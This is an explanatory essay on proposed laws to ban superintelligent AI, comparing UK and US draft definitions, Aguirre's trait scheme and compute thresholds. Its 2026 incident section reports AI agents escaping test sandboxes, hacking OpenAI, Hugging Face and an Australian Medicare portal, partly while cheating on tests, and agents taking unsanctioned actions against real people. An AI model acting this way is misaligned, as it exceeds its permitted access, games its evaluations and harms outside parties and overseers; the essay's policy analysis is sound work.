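# Mandatory rules to keep humans in control of AI while keeping the benefits of narrower systems

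## What do these proposals ask for, and why?

Proposals to keep humans in control of artificial intelligence (AI) would use binding law to stop or tightly restrict the development of superintelligent systems, while allowing more limited AI to develop. They include draft statutes, campaign statements and plans for an international agreement. In September, Perrigo reported on bills with this aim in the United States and the United Kingdom (*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). At the end of November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged other countries to support the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Supporters disagree about how strict the law should be, but most assume that legislators can identify the dangerous part of AI development and regulate it without much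 damage to the rest.

### The basic terms

Most current AI comes from machine learning, in which engineers expose a program to large amounts of data until it can turn inputs into useful outputs without anyone having written out the rules. In a briefing, a California State Assembly committee calls this exposure "training" and the resulting algorithm a "model". Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running continuously for a hundred days, perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

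A narrow AI is a system for one task or field, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins. A general-purpose model, such as a version of Anthropic's Claude, can do many unrelated tasks, including writing software, translating a letter and explaining a tax form. "Narrower AI" is a broader term than narrow AI and covers any system whose limits in generality, autonomy or ability keep it below a rule's threshold. It includes AlphaFold and might also include a general-purpose model with some abilities removed.

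Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. A hypothetical example is a single system that outperforms the best physicists at physics, the best negotiators at negotiation, and the best people in most other skilled work. The Statement on Superintelligence, a public call for a ban from October 2025, concerned AI vastly more capable than humans, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The campaign group ControlAI prefers to define superintelligence by its power, and its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, describes it as "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Testers can measure ability at least roughly, but power also depends on what a system has access to and who resists it, so a regulator would struggle to apply ControlAI's definition to a model still in the laboratory.

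Human control means that people and their institutions can direct, correct and shut down AI systems. For example, an engineer exercises it when she notices an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself) behaving oddly and shuts it down.

Automated AI research means AI systems designing and training better AI systems. Anthropic has reported that AI leads 26% of its research and development while people only supervise, up from under 1% in February 2026. That figure appears in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German-language summary of a letter to Burnham from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed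 most of the acceleration to AI doing the research, with substantial uncertainty. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, broadly agreed in a letter to a parliamentary committee, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when each generation of AI builds the next.

### What the campaign asks legislators to sign

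The core proposal appears in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which asks the UK government to deliver on its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They say that specialised AI, for instance in medicine and science, helps the economy and improves public services, but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security".

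By 5 May 2026, 125 UK legislators had signed: 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between Commons and Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. This breakdown comes from an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author, both members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI. They report that nearly half of the politicians who met the campaign and didn't already support it went on to sign. The signatories come from different parties and include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. According to the same post, ministers had at least 530 documented meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI, though ControlAI aimed its effort at backbenchers.

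Signing this statement does not commit anyone to a ban, so a legislator who wants only a licensing system could sign it. A smaller group has gone further. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to back a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would prohibit superintelligence, and to seek an international agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

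### The argument, step by step

The case for such rules has four premises and a conclusion. Each faces a test under a later heading.

| Step | Claim | Where the test comes |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Superintelligence may escape human control. | *What does the evidence support, and what would settle the rest?* |
| Premise 2 | The danger comes from a small, identifiable part of AI development. | *How can a law define superintelligence without catching narrower AI?* and *Can computing power or capability tests mark the line?* |
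| Premise 3 | Most of AI's benefits do not need that part. | *How much of AI's economic benefit would survive, and at what cost?* |
| Premise 4 | Companies will not hold back unaided. | *What does a law add to companies' voluntary commitments?* |
| Conclusion | The law should therefore bind that part and nothing else. | *How would a regulator detect and stop violations?* and *Can the rules work if other countries do not follow them?* |

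The AI Security Institute (2026) recently warned about loss of control in a letter to Burnham on 29 November. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe (both passages quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also judged that existing safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The number of agents also makes supervision harder. According to ai-monitor, roughly 30,000 work at once on Anthropic's internal platform.

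ControlAI makes the stronger claim that no method exists to contain or control a superintelligent system. Nobody has such a system to test methods on, so this claim is a forecast. The institute's more modest finding is enough to support the premise, which is only about what may happen. Most of the disagreement is about how much restriction that possibility can justify.

A small, identifiable danger is hard to single out when the same skills have ordinary commercial uses. Automated AI research seems a natural candidate because it could quickly take systems beyond human oversight, but it depends largely on the ordinary programming skill that customers pay for. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, observes that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies.

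The premise about benefits is also open to question. ControlAI's statement credits specialised AIs with progress in science and medicine. Amodei, in the same essay, described advances in biology, physics and mathematics similar to those in coding, and he was writing about AI models in general. If general-purpose models end up producing much of the scientific benefit, a rule that exempted only narrow systems would block much more of it than the statement implies. A rule that also exempted today's general-purpose models would block less, at least at first.

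Some AI company leaders concede that companies will not restrain themselves. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei in January called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very difficult to impose any restraints on it at all. Anthropic later declined to give the parliamentary committee an unredacted copy of METR's report, partly because the details could speed up other developers. In a reply also headed *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote that this reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier companies, those training the most capable models, put competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

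There is evidence against the premise that a company would not give up pursuing superintelligence while its rivals carried on. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and held it back. But withholding one product tells us little about whether a company would stop pursuing superintelligence.

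Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion because they think no state could enforce the rule or that a rival state would ignore it. Browne (2026), the former defence secretary, argued in a commentary for the defence institute RUSI that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. That holds for governments that share his view of the danger, but a government confident of keeping control would see it differently.

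### What made this a live issue in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. The models got around the restrictions, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No one had told them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause was agents trying to cheat on their test by finding solutions online. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", quarantined the model and delayed some of its training runs.

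Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had hacked real-world systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Incident Report*, published in August by the AI Security Institute, the UK's official tester, describes one test in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

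In September, the Australian government revealed an earlier case. An OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare Statistics Portal, a site for data on the public health insurance scheme, in June and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the matter in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how late the company had come forward (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). His government has since proposed an AI safety regulator (iTnews, *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*).

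Miotti (2026), writing for ControlAI in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, drew the lesson from these incidents that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The incidents support the worry about control, because developers lost track of what their own agents were doing. They give less support to a law aimed at superintelligence alone, since the agents involved fell far short of ControlAI's definition of it. The July tests also ran with reduced safeguards, so a sceptic can read them as a failure of laboratory security, which ordinary rules could address.

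### The options, from weakest to strongest

Voluntary commitments are public safety promises that companies are not legally required to keep. Burnham took this approach in November, asking AI companies to be transparent and offering them independent evaluation by the AI Security Institute. Companies can change their promises as fast as the technology changes. They can also abandon them when a competitor pulls ahead, which is why Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, says in her endorsement of ControlAI that governments cannot leave superintelligence to voluntary commitments.

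Transparency duties require developers to disclose what their models can do, how they tested them and what went wrong. Amodei said in January that legislation should start with these duties, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). ARI's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026) asked the US administration in July for clear transparency rules, evaluation before deployment and oversight of the riskiest releases. A reporting deadline would have addressed Albanese's complaint about the Medicare case, but it would not restrict what developers can build.

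Under an approval regime, a developer needs a government's permission before it trains or releases a model. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wants an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for new AI tools, Ahmed reported. By June, Amodei had also come to argue that government should block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The timing of approval matters. A check at release would have missed the model behind most of the July intrusion, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. The US senator Jim Banks raised this gap in an August letter, writing that unreleased models may fall outside existing oversight altogether (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

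In an essay at the start of December, Amodei went beyond approval and proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, so that people stay involved in developing each new system. The limit was one of his five principles for legislation.

A ban forbids development either permanently or until some condition holds. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Drafters must also decide how much work short of superintelligence to ban. A ban on superintelligence alone may apply too late to help, because a developer could lawfully do everything except the last step. ControlAI therefore wants policies that also target precursors, meaning the capabilities, resources or research aims that lead towards superintelligence. Each precursor included brings the ban closer to work that companies already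 do every day.

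## How can a law define superintelligence without catching narrower AI?

A legal definition of superintelligence has to let a developer know before a training run whether the resulting system would be lawful, and let a court settle the same question afterwards from evidence. Ordinary usage doesn't help drafters much. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the word generally means a theoretical AI beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is itself a theoretical AI that could equal human reasoning. In September President Donald Trump told the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake.

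Drafters have tried to define superintelligence by what a system could do to a state, how it compares with people, and which traits it combines. The main UK and US texts also list precursors, and these lists cover far more of today's narrower AI than the main definitions do.

### By effect: the UK draft

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft UK statute, defines superintelligence by the harm an AI system could do, without mentioning intelligence. Clause 2 describes an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. This covers almost everything built with machine learning but excludes, for example, a payroll program that follows fixed rules. Under clause 3, an AI system is a superintelligence if it could seriously harm British national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert,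 or render ineffective" certain human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

Under clause 3, a program that outdid every living mathematician but could not threaten the state would be lawful, as would AlphaFold or a translation service. The definition does not use test scores, so it contains no benchmark that could go out of date.

Nobody can safely test whether a model could get the better of the army or the intelligence services. A developer would have to infer the answer from smaller signs, and two honest experts could disagree.

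The wording also covers some systems that few people would call superintelligent, because clause 3 does not require a system to be general or to act on its own. A program that only finds and exploits flaws in military communications might, in the hands of a hostile state, disable part of Britain's air defences. It would then neutralise the armed forces and seriously damage national security, even if human officers chose every target. A large swarm of AI-guided drones raises the same problem, and since the draft binds the Crown, the Ministry of Defence could not assume that its own swarm was exempt. A judge might well refuse to call a guided weapon a superintelligence, but would have to rely on the Act's evident purpose to do so.

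ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, proposed with Alex Sobel, avoids this problem. It would let a minister shut down data centres in an emergency, and it defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The word "autonomously" excludes the tool that officers direct. The "and" requires a system to be capable of all three things, so a program able to attack one country's networks would probably not qualify. However, a prosecutor or minister would have more to prove. An AI that had escaped its developers' control and could cripple British infrastructure might still fall outside the definition if the rest of the world stayed stable.

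### By comparison with people: the US bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) in September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people in most areas of mental work or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would ban any such system. It would separately pause work on "advanced" AI, which it defines by training compute.

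The part about disempowering humanity is another definition by effect. It is harder to meet than clause 3 of the UK draft in one respect, because it excludes systems that can only carry out a human's plan. But the harm may not have to be worldwide. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar that came out before the bill's text, counted overthrowing or undermining the US government as disempowering humanity. Few narrow tools could both plan and carry out such an act. The comparison with human performance is a bigger problem.

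The bill's definition of superintelligence seems to have changed during September. The early summary by Sanders and Casar covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". By the time the bill was introduced, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also described a system that "exceeds" human ability.

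The difference matters because of the objection that the sponsors have defined human-level AI and called it superintelligence. The objection is correct about the summary, since most researchers would use the term AGI for an AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Replacing "match or exceed" with "exceed" answers only part of the objection, because the definition would still cover a system that is only slightly better than people.

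Whether a law covers a model also depends heavily on which people the regulator compares it with. Suppose a regulator lists a hundred kinds of mental work, and a model outdoes the average adult at seventy of them and the leading specialists at fifteen. The model would be a banned superintelligence if the standard were the average adult, but would fall far short if the standard were the specialists. The choice of tasks could matter as much, since translation and short programming exercises would favour the model and year-long projects would favour people.

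The summary also covered any AI that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. Without wording like this, a developer could train a superintelligent model, instruct it to discuss only train timetables, and present it as narrower AI. The wording means that whether the law covers a restricted general-purpose model would depend partly on what the model could do once somebody removed the restriction. This is a problem for companies that sell such models as narrower AI, unless the restriction is hard to undo.

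Sanders gave a reason for setting the threshold low when he asked Cappelletti whether anyone wants an AI that "when it becomes smarter than human beings could act independently of human control". If the danger starts once AI is smarter than humans, a law that banned only AI far above the human level would permit systems it was meant to prevent. This is a reasonable argument for banning AI somewhat above the human level, but it gives the bill a lower threshold than the Statement on Superintelligence, which concerned AI vastly more capable than humans, so a legislator could consistently agree with the Statement and vote against the bill.

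### By combination of traits: Aguirre's scheme

The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he asks regulators to consider autonomy, generality and intelligence together. Autonomy is how far a system can pursue a goal without supervision, generality is the range of tasks it can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in this sense, but it covers one subject and runs only when a scientist uses it. A driverless taxi is autonomous and drives well but can do nothing else. A chatbot that only answers questions is general and intelligent but has little autonomy.

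Aguirre's rules get stricter the more of the three traits a system has. If a system is strong in one trait, its developer would have few duties. If it is strong in two, the developer would have to register it and give regulators a documented case that it is safe to deploy. Developers would need approval before training a system strong in all three, and Aguirre would ban the very largest outright through a limit on computing power. The idea is that people can more easily keep control of a system that lacks at least one trait. If a highly intelligent, general system waits for instructions, its users still make the decisions, and an autonomous but specialized system can cause harm only within a limited field.

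This definition fits the distinction between superintelligence and narrower AI better than the other two do, and companies can stay on the lightly regulated side by leaving out a trait. But each trait is a matter of degree, so someone still has to choose three cut-offs. Customers can also easily add autonomy later, without further training, by connecting a question-answering model to software that lets it choose its own next step and use a computer. Many commercial coding agents in 2026 would score highly on all three traits, so a regulator applying the scheme today would have to place them in its strictest tiers.

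The definition would also miss some dangerous narrow systems. A program that attacks computer networks by itself is autonomous and skilled but not general, so the rules for the most dangerous group would not apply to it. Aguirre's scheme would still require a safety case for it, and ordinary criminal law would cover many of its uses.

### The UK draft's resources, skills and accelerants

Nobody can directly test whether an AI could overcome a state, so ControlAI's draft also sets rules for the precursors to such a system, which it divides into resources, skills and accelerants.

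A precursor resource is a measurable input essential to a process that contributes materially to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list compute, meaning the capacity of chips designed or configured mainly to speed up AI work, and could add other resources. Regulated suppliers would record who received a listed resource and, if they knew, why. A hospital that rented chips to train an AI system to read scans would appear in a supplier's register but could still train the system.

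A precursor skill is a capability whose growth reasonably suggests that a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The draft requires the Home Secretary to list four:

- breaking into computer systems
- persuading or deceiving people into seriously harmful acts
- obtaining enough money or credit to acquire things such as infrastructure, services and staff
- developing high-risk technology

The rules on skills apply to improvements in those skills. For example, a company could keep a model that was already good at hacking, but it would have to take prescribed precautions against making that model or its successor materially better at hacking.

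The definition of high-risk technology in clause 5(3)(c) could catch narrow tools. It lists chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as "weapons, vehicles, robotic systems or unmanned systems capable of causing physical harm". Almost any vehicle can cause physical harm. An AI that designs small drones for surveying crops would seem to fit, since a falling drone can injure a farmer. The AI's maker could reply that the clause concerns technologies that pose a "substantial risk" to public safety or national security, and that the list only gives examples of these. The words "including, in particular" allow both readings.

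Most cases under clause 5 depend on the word "independently", which appears in the definition of every skill. A system has a skill independently if it can exercise that skill without people having meaningful control over the main steps, for example when their involvement is nominal or they only supply access and carry out the system's directions. The clause therefore covers a drone-design program that can turn a single sentence into a finished design, but not one that needs an engineer to choose the frame, the motors and the layout at each step. The test is what the system can do, so a firm's close supervision would not exempt a program that could do the work alone.

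A precursor accelerant is a research aim that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The draft requires the Home Secretary to list automated AI research and development as one. Under clause 6(2), this includes generating hypotheses, designing or training AI systems, producing training data and running whole research workflows. Clause 6(2)(f) adds designing, testing or manufacturing hardware "primarily intended" for AI, which would cover a narrow tool that can only lay out AI chips but exempt the same tool when it works on chips for washing machines.

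The deciding phrase here is "material autonomy". Under clause 6(3), an AI acts with material autonomy when it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage. Suppose a program proposes a floor plan for an AI chip, an engineer approves it, and they then do the same for the wiring. This work is lawful. If the program goes from specification to finished layout overnight and nobody approves the stages between, its operator is pursuing a forbidden objective. The draft doesn't define a "material stage". Its cross-references also need correcting, because clause 6(3) applies its test to itself instead of to clause 6(2), where "material autonomy" appears.

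Clause 6 also counts a hospital's software that automatically designs and trains better scan readers as automated AI research, because "AI system" has the broad meaning given in clause 2. The drafters may not have wanted this. The hospital's best defence is that clause 6(1) requires an accelerant to be an aim that would make superintelligence significantly more likely, and better scan readers probably wouldn't. But a hospital lawyer would prefer an express exemption to an argument about probability, and the draft has none for narrow AI.

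The draft's rules on skills include some protection against overreach. Before setting precautions, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament evidence that they restricted no more than the identified threats required, and the burden on each developer would have to be proportionate to the risk. But the precautions must also address abilities that are not precursor skills but are likely to improve them. General programming is one example, because a model that understands software better will usually be better at breaking into it. The draft's effect on coding assistants would therefore depend heavily on these regulations.

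### The US bill's six characteristics

The US bill uses a single list of six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, each of which it calls a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", according to a November article by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason. The first is an ability to automate AI research and development, or to "greatly accelerate" it. Another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call names three more, which are deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and giving "uplift" (help beyond what a person could get otherwise) to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sixth is probably resistance to being switched off, since the statement in Gizmodo mentions "subverting shutdown commands" among the abilities the bill would outlaw.

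Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any of the six, and use inside a company would count as deployment. The list therefore applies to what a system can do now, while the UK draft's rules on skills concern improvement. Because anyone can download and run an open-weight model, a hobbyist with a capable one on a home computer might be breaking the law by possessing it, even without having trained anything.

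Several of the characteristics, read literally, also fit simple programs. A poker program bluffs, which is a way of deceiving humans, and a spam filter that retrains itself every night on new messages arguably modifies its own functions. These readings sound absurd, and the phrase "could lead to" might rule them out if a prosecutor had to show in each case that the characteristic could lead to superintelligence. But if the six characteristics count automatically because Congress has listed them, the poker program would be covered.

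### Seven systems under each definition

The table applies the wording to seven kinds of system. No court has ruled on any of these texts, so the entries are interpretations of the language, not predictions of how a court would rule.

| System | UK draft: superintelligence (clause 3) | UK draft: precursor clauses | US bill: superintelligence | US bill: precursor traits | Aguirre: strong traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
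| Protein-structure predictor | No | No, while scientists choose the proteins and use the results | No | Arguable, if it gives uplift to biological weapons design | Intelligence |
| Medical image classifier | No | No for the classifier; arguable for software that builds classifiers automatically | No | No | Intelligence |
| General model confined to customer service | No, unless the underlying model could defeat state bodies | Possible, if it can manipulate people independently | Depends on the underlying model and how easily someone could remove the limits | Possible, through deception or the underlying model's other abilities | Intelligence; generality if the limits are weak |
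| Coding agent | Unlikely | Yes, if it can hack independently or does AI research without staged approval | Not for coding alone | Yes, if it can hack or automate AI research | Often all three |
| Narrow cyber-attack tool | Yes, if it could disable defence or policing and seriously damage security | Yes, if it can work independently | Unlikely, unless it could plan and carry out an attack that undermined the US government | Yes | Autonomy and intelligence |
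| AI-chip designer | No | Yes under 6(2)(f), without staged approval | No | Arguable, if better chips "greatly accelerate" AI research | Intelligence, sometimes autonomy |
| Drone designer | No, for ordinary drones | Yes under 5(3)(c), if it can design independently | No | Unlikely | Intelligence, sometimes autonomy |

The main definitions don't cover most narrow tools. The exceptions are weapons or close to weapons, and they arise mainly under the UK's clause 3. The results in the precursor columns are quite different, and under the UK draft they usually depend on how much a person has to do. A company could often comply by redesigning its product or its working methods.

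The US list offers less room for that, because the traits as Reason and Roll Call describe them have no equivalent of "independently" or "material autonomy". The UK draft doesn't catch the protein-structure predictor, because a scientist directs the work. Under the US bill, the scientist's role doesn't clearly exempt it, because uplift means help that a machine gives to a person. Anyone defending the predictor would have to argue that knowing a protein's shape contributes too little to weapons design, which would be easier for some proteins than for others.

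The customer-service model is difficult under every text because a regulator has to decide whether "the system" is the product customers use or the general-purpose model underneath. Judging the product would protect ordinary businesses but give developers an easy way round the law. If the regulator judged the underlying model, a furniture shop's chatbot could become unlawful because of a skill no customer had ever used.

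### Would the US list outlaw today's models?

In Reason, Schlangen argues that the US bill would criminalise AI already in use. His best evidence is that its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, said when they introduced it that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities, and a system needs only one listed ability to meet its definition of superintelligence.

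Automated research is the more disputable of the two. It is unclear whether the speed-up METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research. Schlangen replies that "automate" does not need the qualifier "greatly". A defender of the bill could say that the text refers to automating the *process* of research, and that AI still leads only a minority of that work at Anthropic. That defence is possible for now, but AI's share grew very quickly during 2026.

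Schlangen is right about hacking. In July, OpenAI's models got round their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which is almost exactly what the trait describes. At least some of the leading general-purpose models of 2026, as they stand, would be illegal under the bill. But the objection does not extend to AI in general, since a medical image classifier has none of the traits, and neither does most of the software that businesses use to forecast demand or read invoices.

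Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and has spoken of the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs", Roll Call reported. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the bill would stop AI altogether, but Schlangen's complaint is about the frontier models. The September summary is more relevant to that complaint. In it, Sanders and Casar wrote that the new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as unauthorised cyberattacks. On this view, a company could remove the forbidden ability and keep the rest of its model as narrower AI instead of destroying it. Whether this would work is partly a technical question, and hacking is a hard case because so much of the skill is ordinary programming.

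A supporter could also accept the charge. The sponsors cited what current models can do as a reason for legislating, so it would be odd for the bill to exempt them. In that case, though, supporters should describe it as a law about today's frontier AI as well as superintelligence. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call in a statement that he praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously, but he still called for "a more measured approach".

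Casar has started to discuss a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). In November he posted "Ban RSI" and told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" might attract some Republicans. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing Act. According to Reason, however, the Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, so a skinny bill would need new language.

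Clause 6 of the UK draft suggests one approach, a rule against AI research that proceeds without human approval at each material stage. Such a rule would leave existing models lawful but restrict how their developers use them. However, clause 6 doesn't require approvers to understand what they approve. An engineer could comply by clicking through fifty AI-written experiment plans in an afternoon, as long as she approved each one in advance. A drafter could address this by copying the wording of clause 5, which disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory".

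## Can computing power or capability tests mark the line?

The definitions in the UK and US bills depend heavily on judgement, so regulators look for something they can measure. Training compute is attractive because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, since they have to reserve the chips and electricity. Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, measure the danger more directly, but nobody can run them before the model exists.

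In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that compute is a practical basis for regulation. The chips that train large models are scarce, expensive and hard to make, whereas anyone can copy software almost for free and send it across a border. Regulators can also count the operations those chips perform and audit the count. But Aguirre concedes that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

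### Counting the operations

The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. To process a token, the model multiplies each active parameter by a value and adds the result to a running total, so it performs two operations per parameter. During training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

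A model with 10¹² active parameters and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Later stages, in which the model practises tasks and the developer rewards its successes, add to the total.

Narrow scientific models can need far less computing power. The 2021 paper in *Nature* that described AlphaFold reported about eleven days of training on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. Each core can perform at most about 6.2 × 10¹³ operations a second, so the run used no more than about 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The language model in the example needs roughly 16,000 times as much. But some scientific models need much more than AlphaFold did. EvolutionaryScale, the developer of the protein-design model ESM3, put its training compute at 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a hundredth of the language model's.

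### Where the rules put the line

The EU, California and New York already have compute thresholds in law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 27, a California bill of December 2026, would go further and slow AI research at the largest companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they also describe several weaknesses in it.

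Aguirre's plan and a draft treaty would ban some training outright based on how much compute it uses. The treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers |
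|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | A presumption that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings duties to test it and report incidents |
| California SB 53 (in force) | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Transparency duties, with more for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act (enacted) | 10²⁶ operations | Safety-framework and incident-reporting duties for large developers |
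| California SB 27 (bill) | 10²⁵ FLOP, plus more than $1 billion of frontier research spending in a year | A cap on the share of compute that goes to frontier research, and a waiting period before a new model may help with that research |
| Aguirre: reporting | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in use | Reports to a regulator |
| Aguirre: caps | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibition |
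| Scher and colleagues: monitored range | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring of the training run |
| Scher and colleagues: strict threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibition |

Aguirre and MIRI both want to prevent superintelligence, but MIRI's prohibition starts at a thousand times less computing power. Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to train a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because they think setting it too high would do much more damage than setting it too low. They also expect better methods to make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

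They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, both above their cautious line. People could keep using existing models like these, but nobody could train a new one with that much compute. ESM3 is also slightly above the line, so a company that wanted to train a similar protein model would need an exception.

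Aguirre's cap has a different problem. When he published it in March 2025, it left developers some room to train larger models. By late 2026 the leading models had taken roughly 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a figure that EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) attributes to David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. The cap would now stop companies from training much larger models, but they could still train new ones of about today's size using any better methods they had found since.

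Sacks objected to a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He pointed out that it was about 100 times below the leading models and warned that the costs would fall on smaller developers, giving better-funded laboratories an advantage. SB 27 largely avoids this problem through its spending condition, which exempts a start-up however large its model. The objection is weaker against duties that cost little to meet, such as filing a report, than against a long approval process.

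### Why a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, a model that once took *C* FLOP to train takes *C* ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years. With a threefold yearly improvement, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, after three years. An equally able version of a model that California's SB 53 covers today could then fall below even the EU's lower threshold.

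A threefold yearly improvement is close to a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It found that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. The uncertainty was large, with plausible halving times from five to fourteen months. After three years, performance that first took 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore require anywhere from 7 × 10²³ to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

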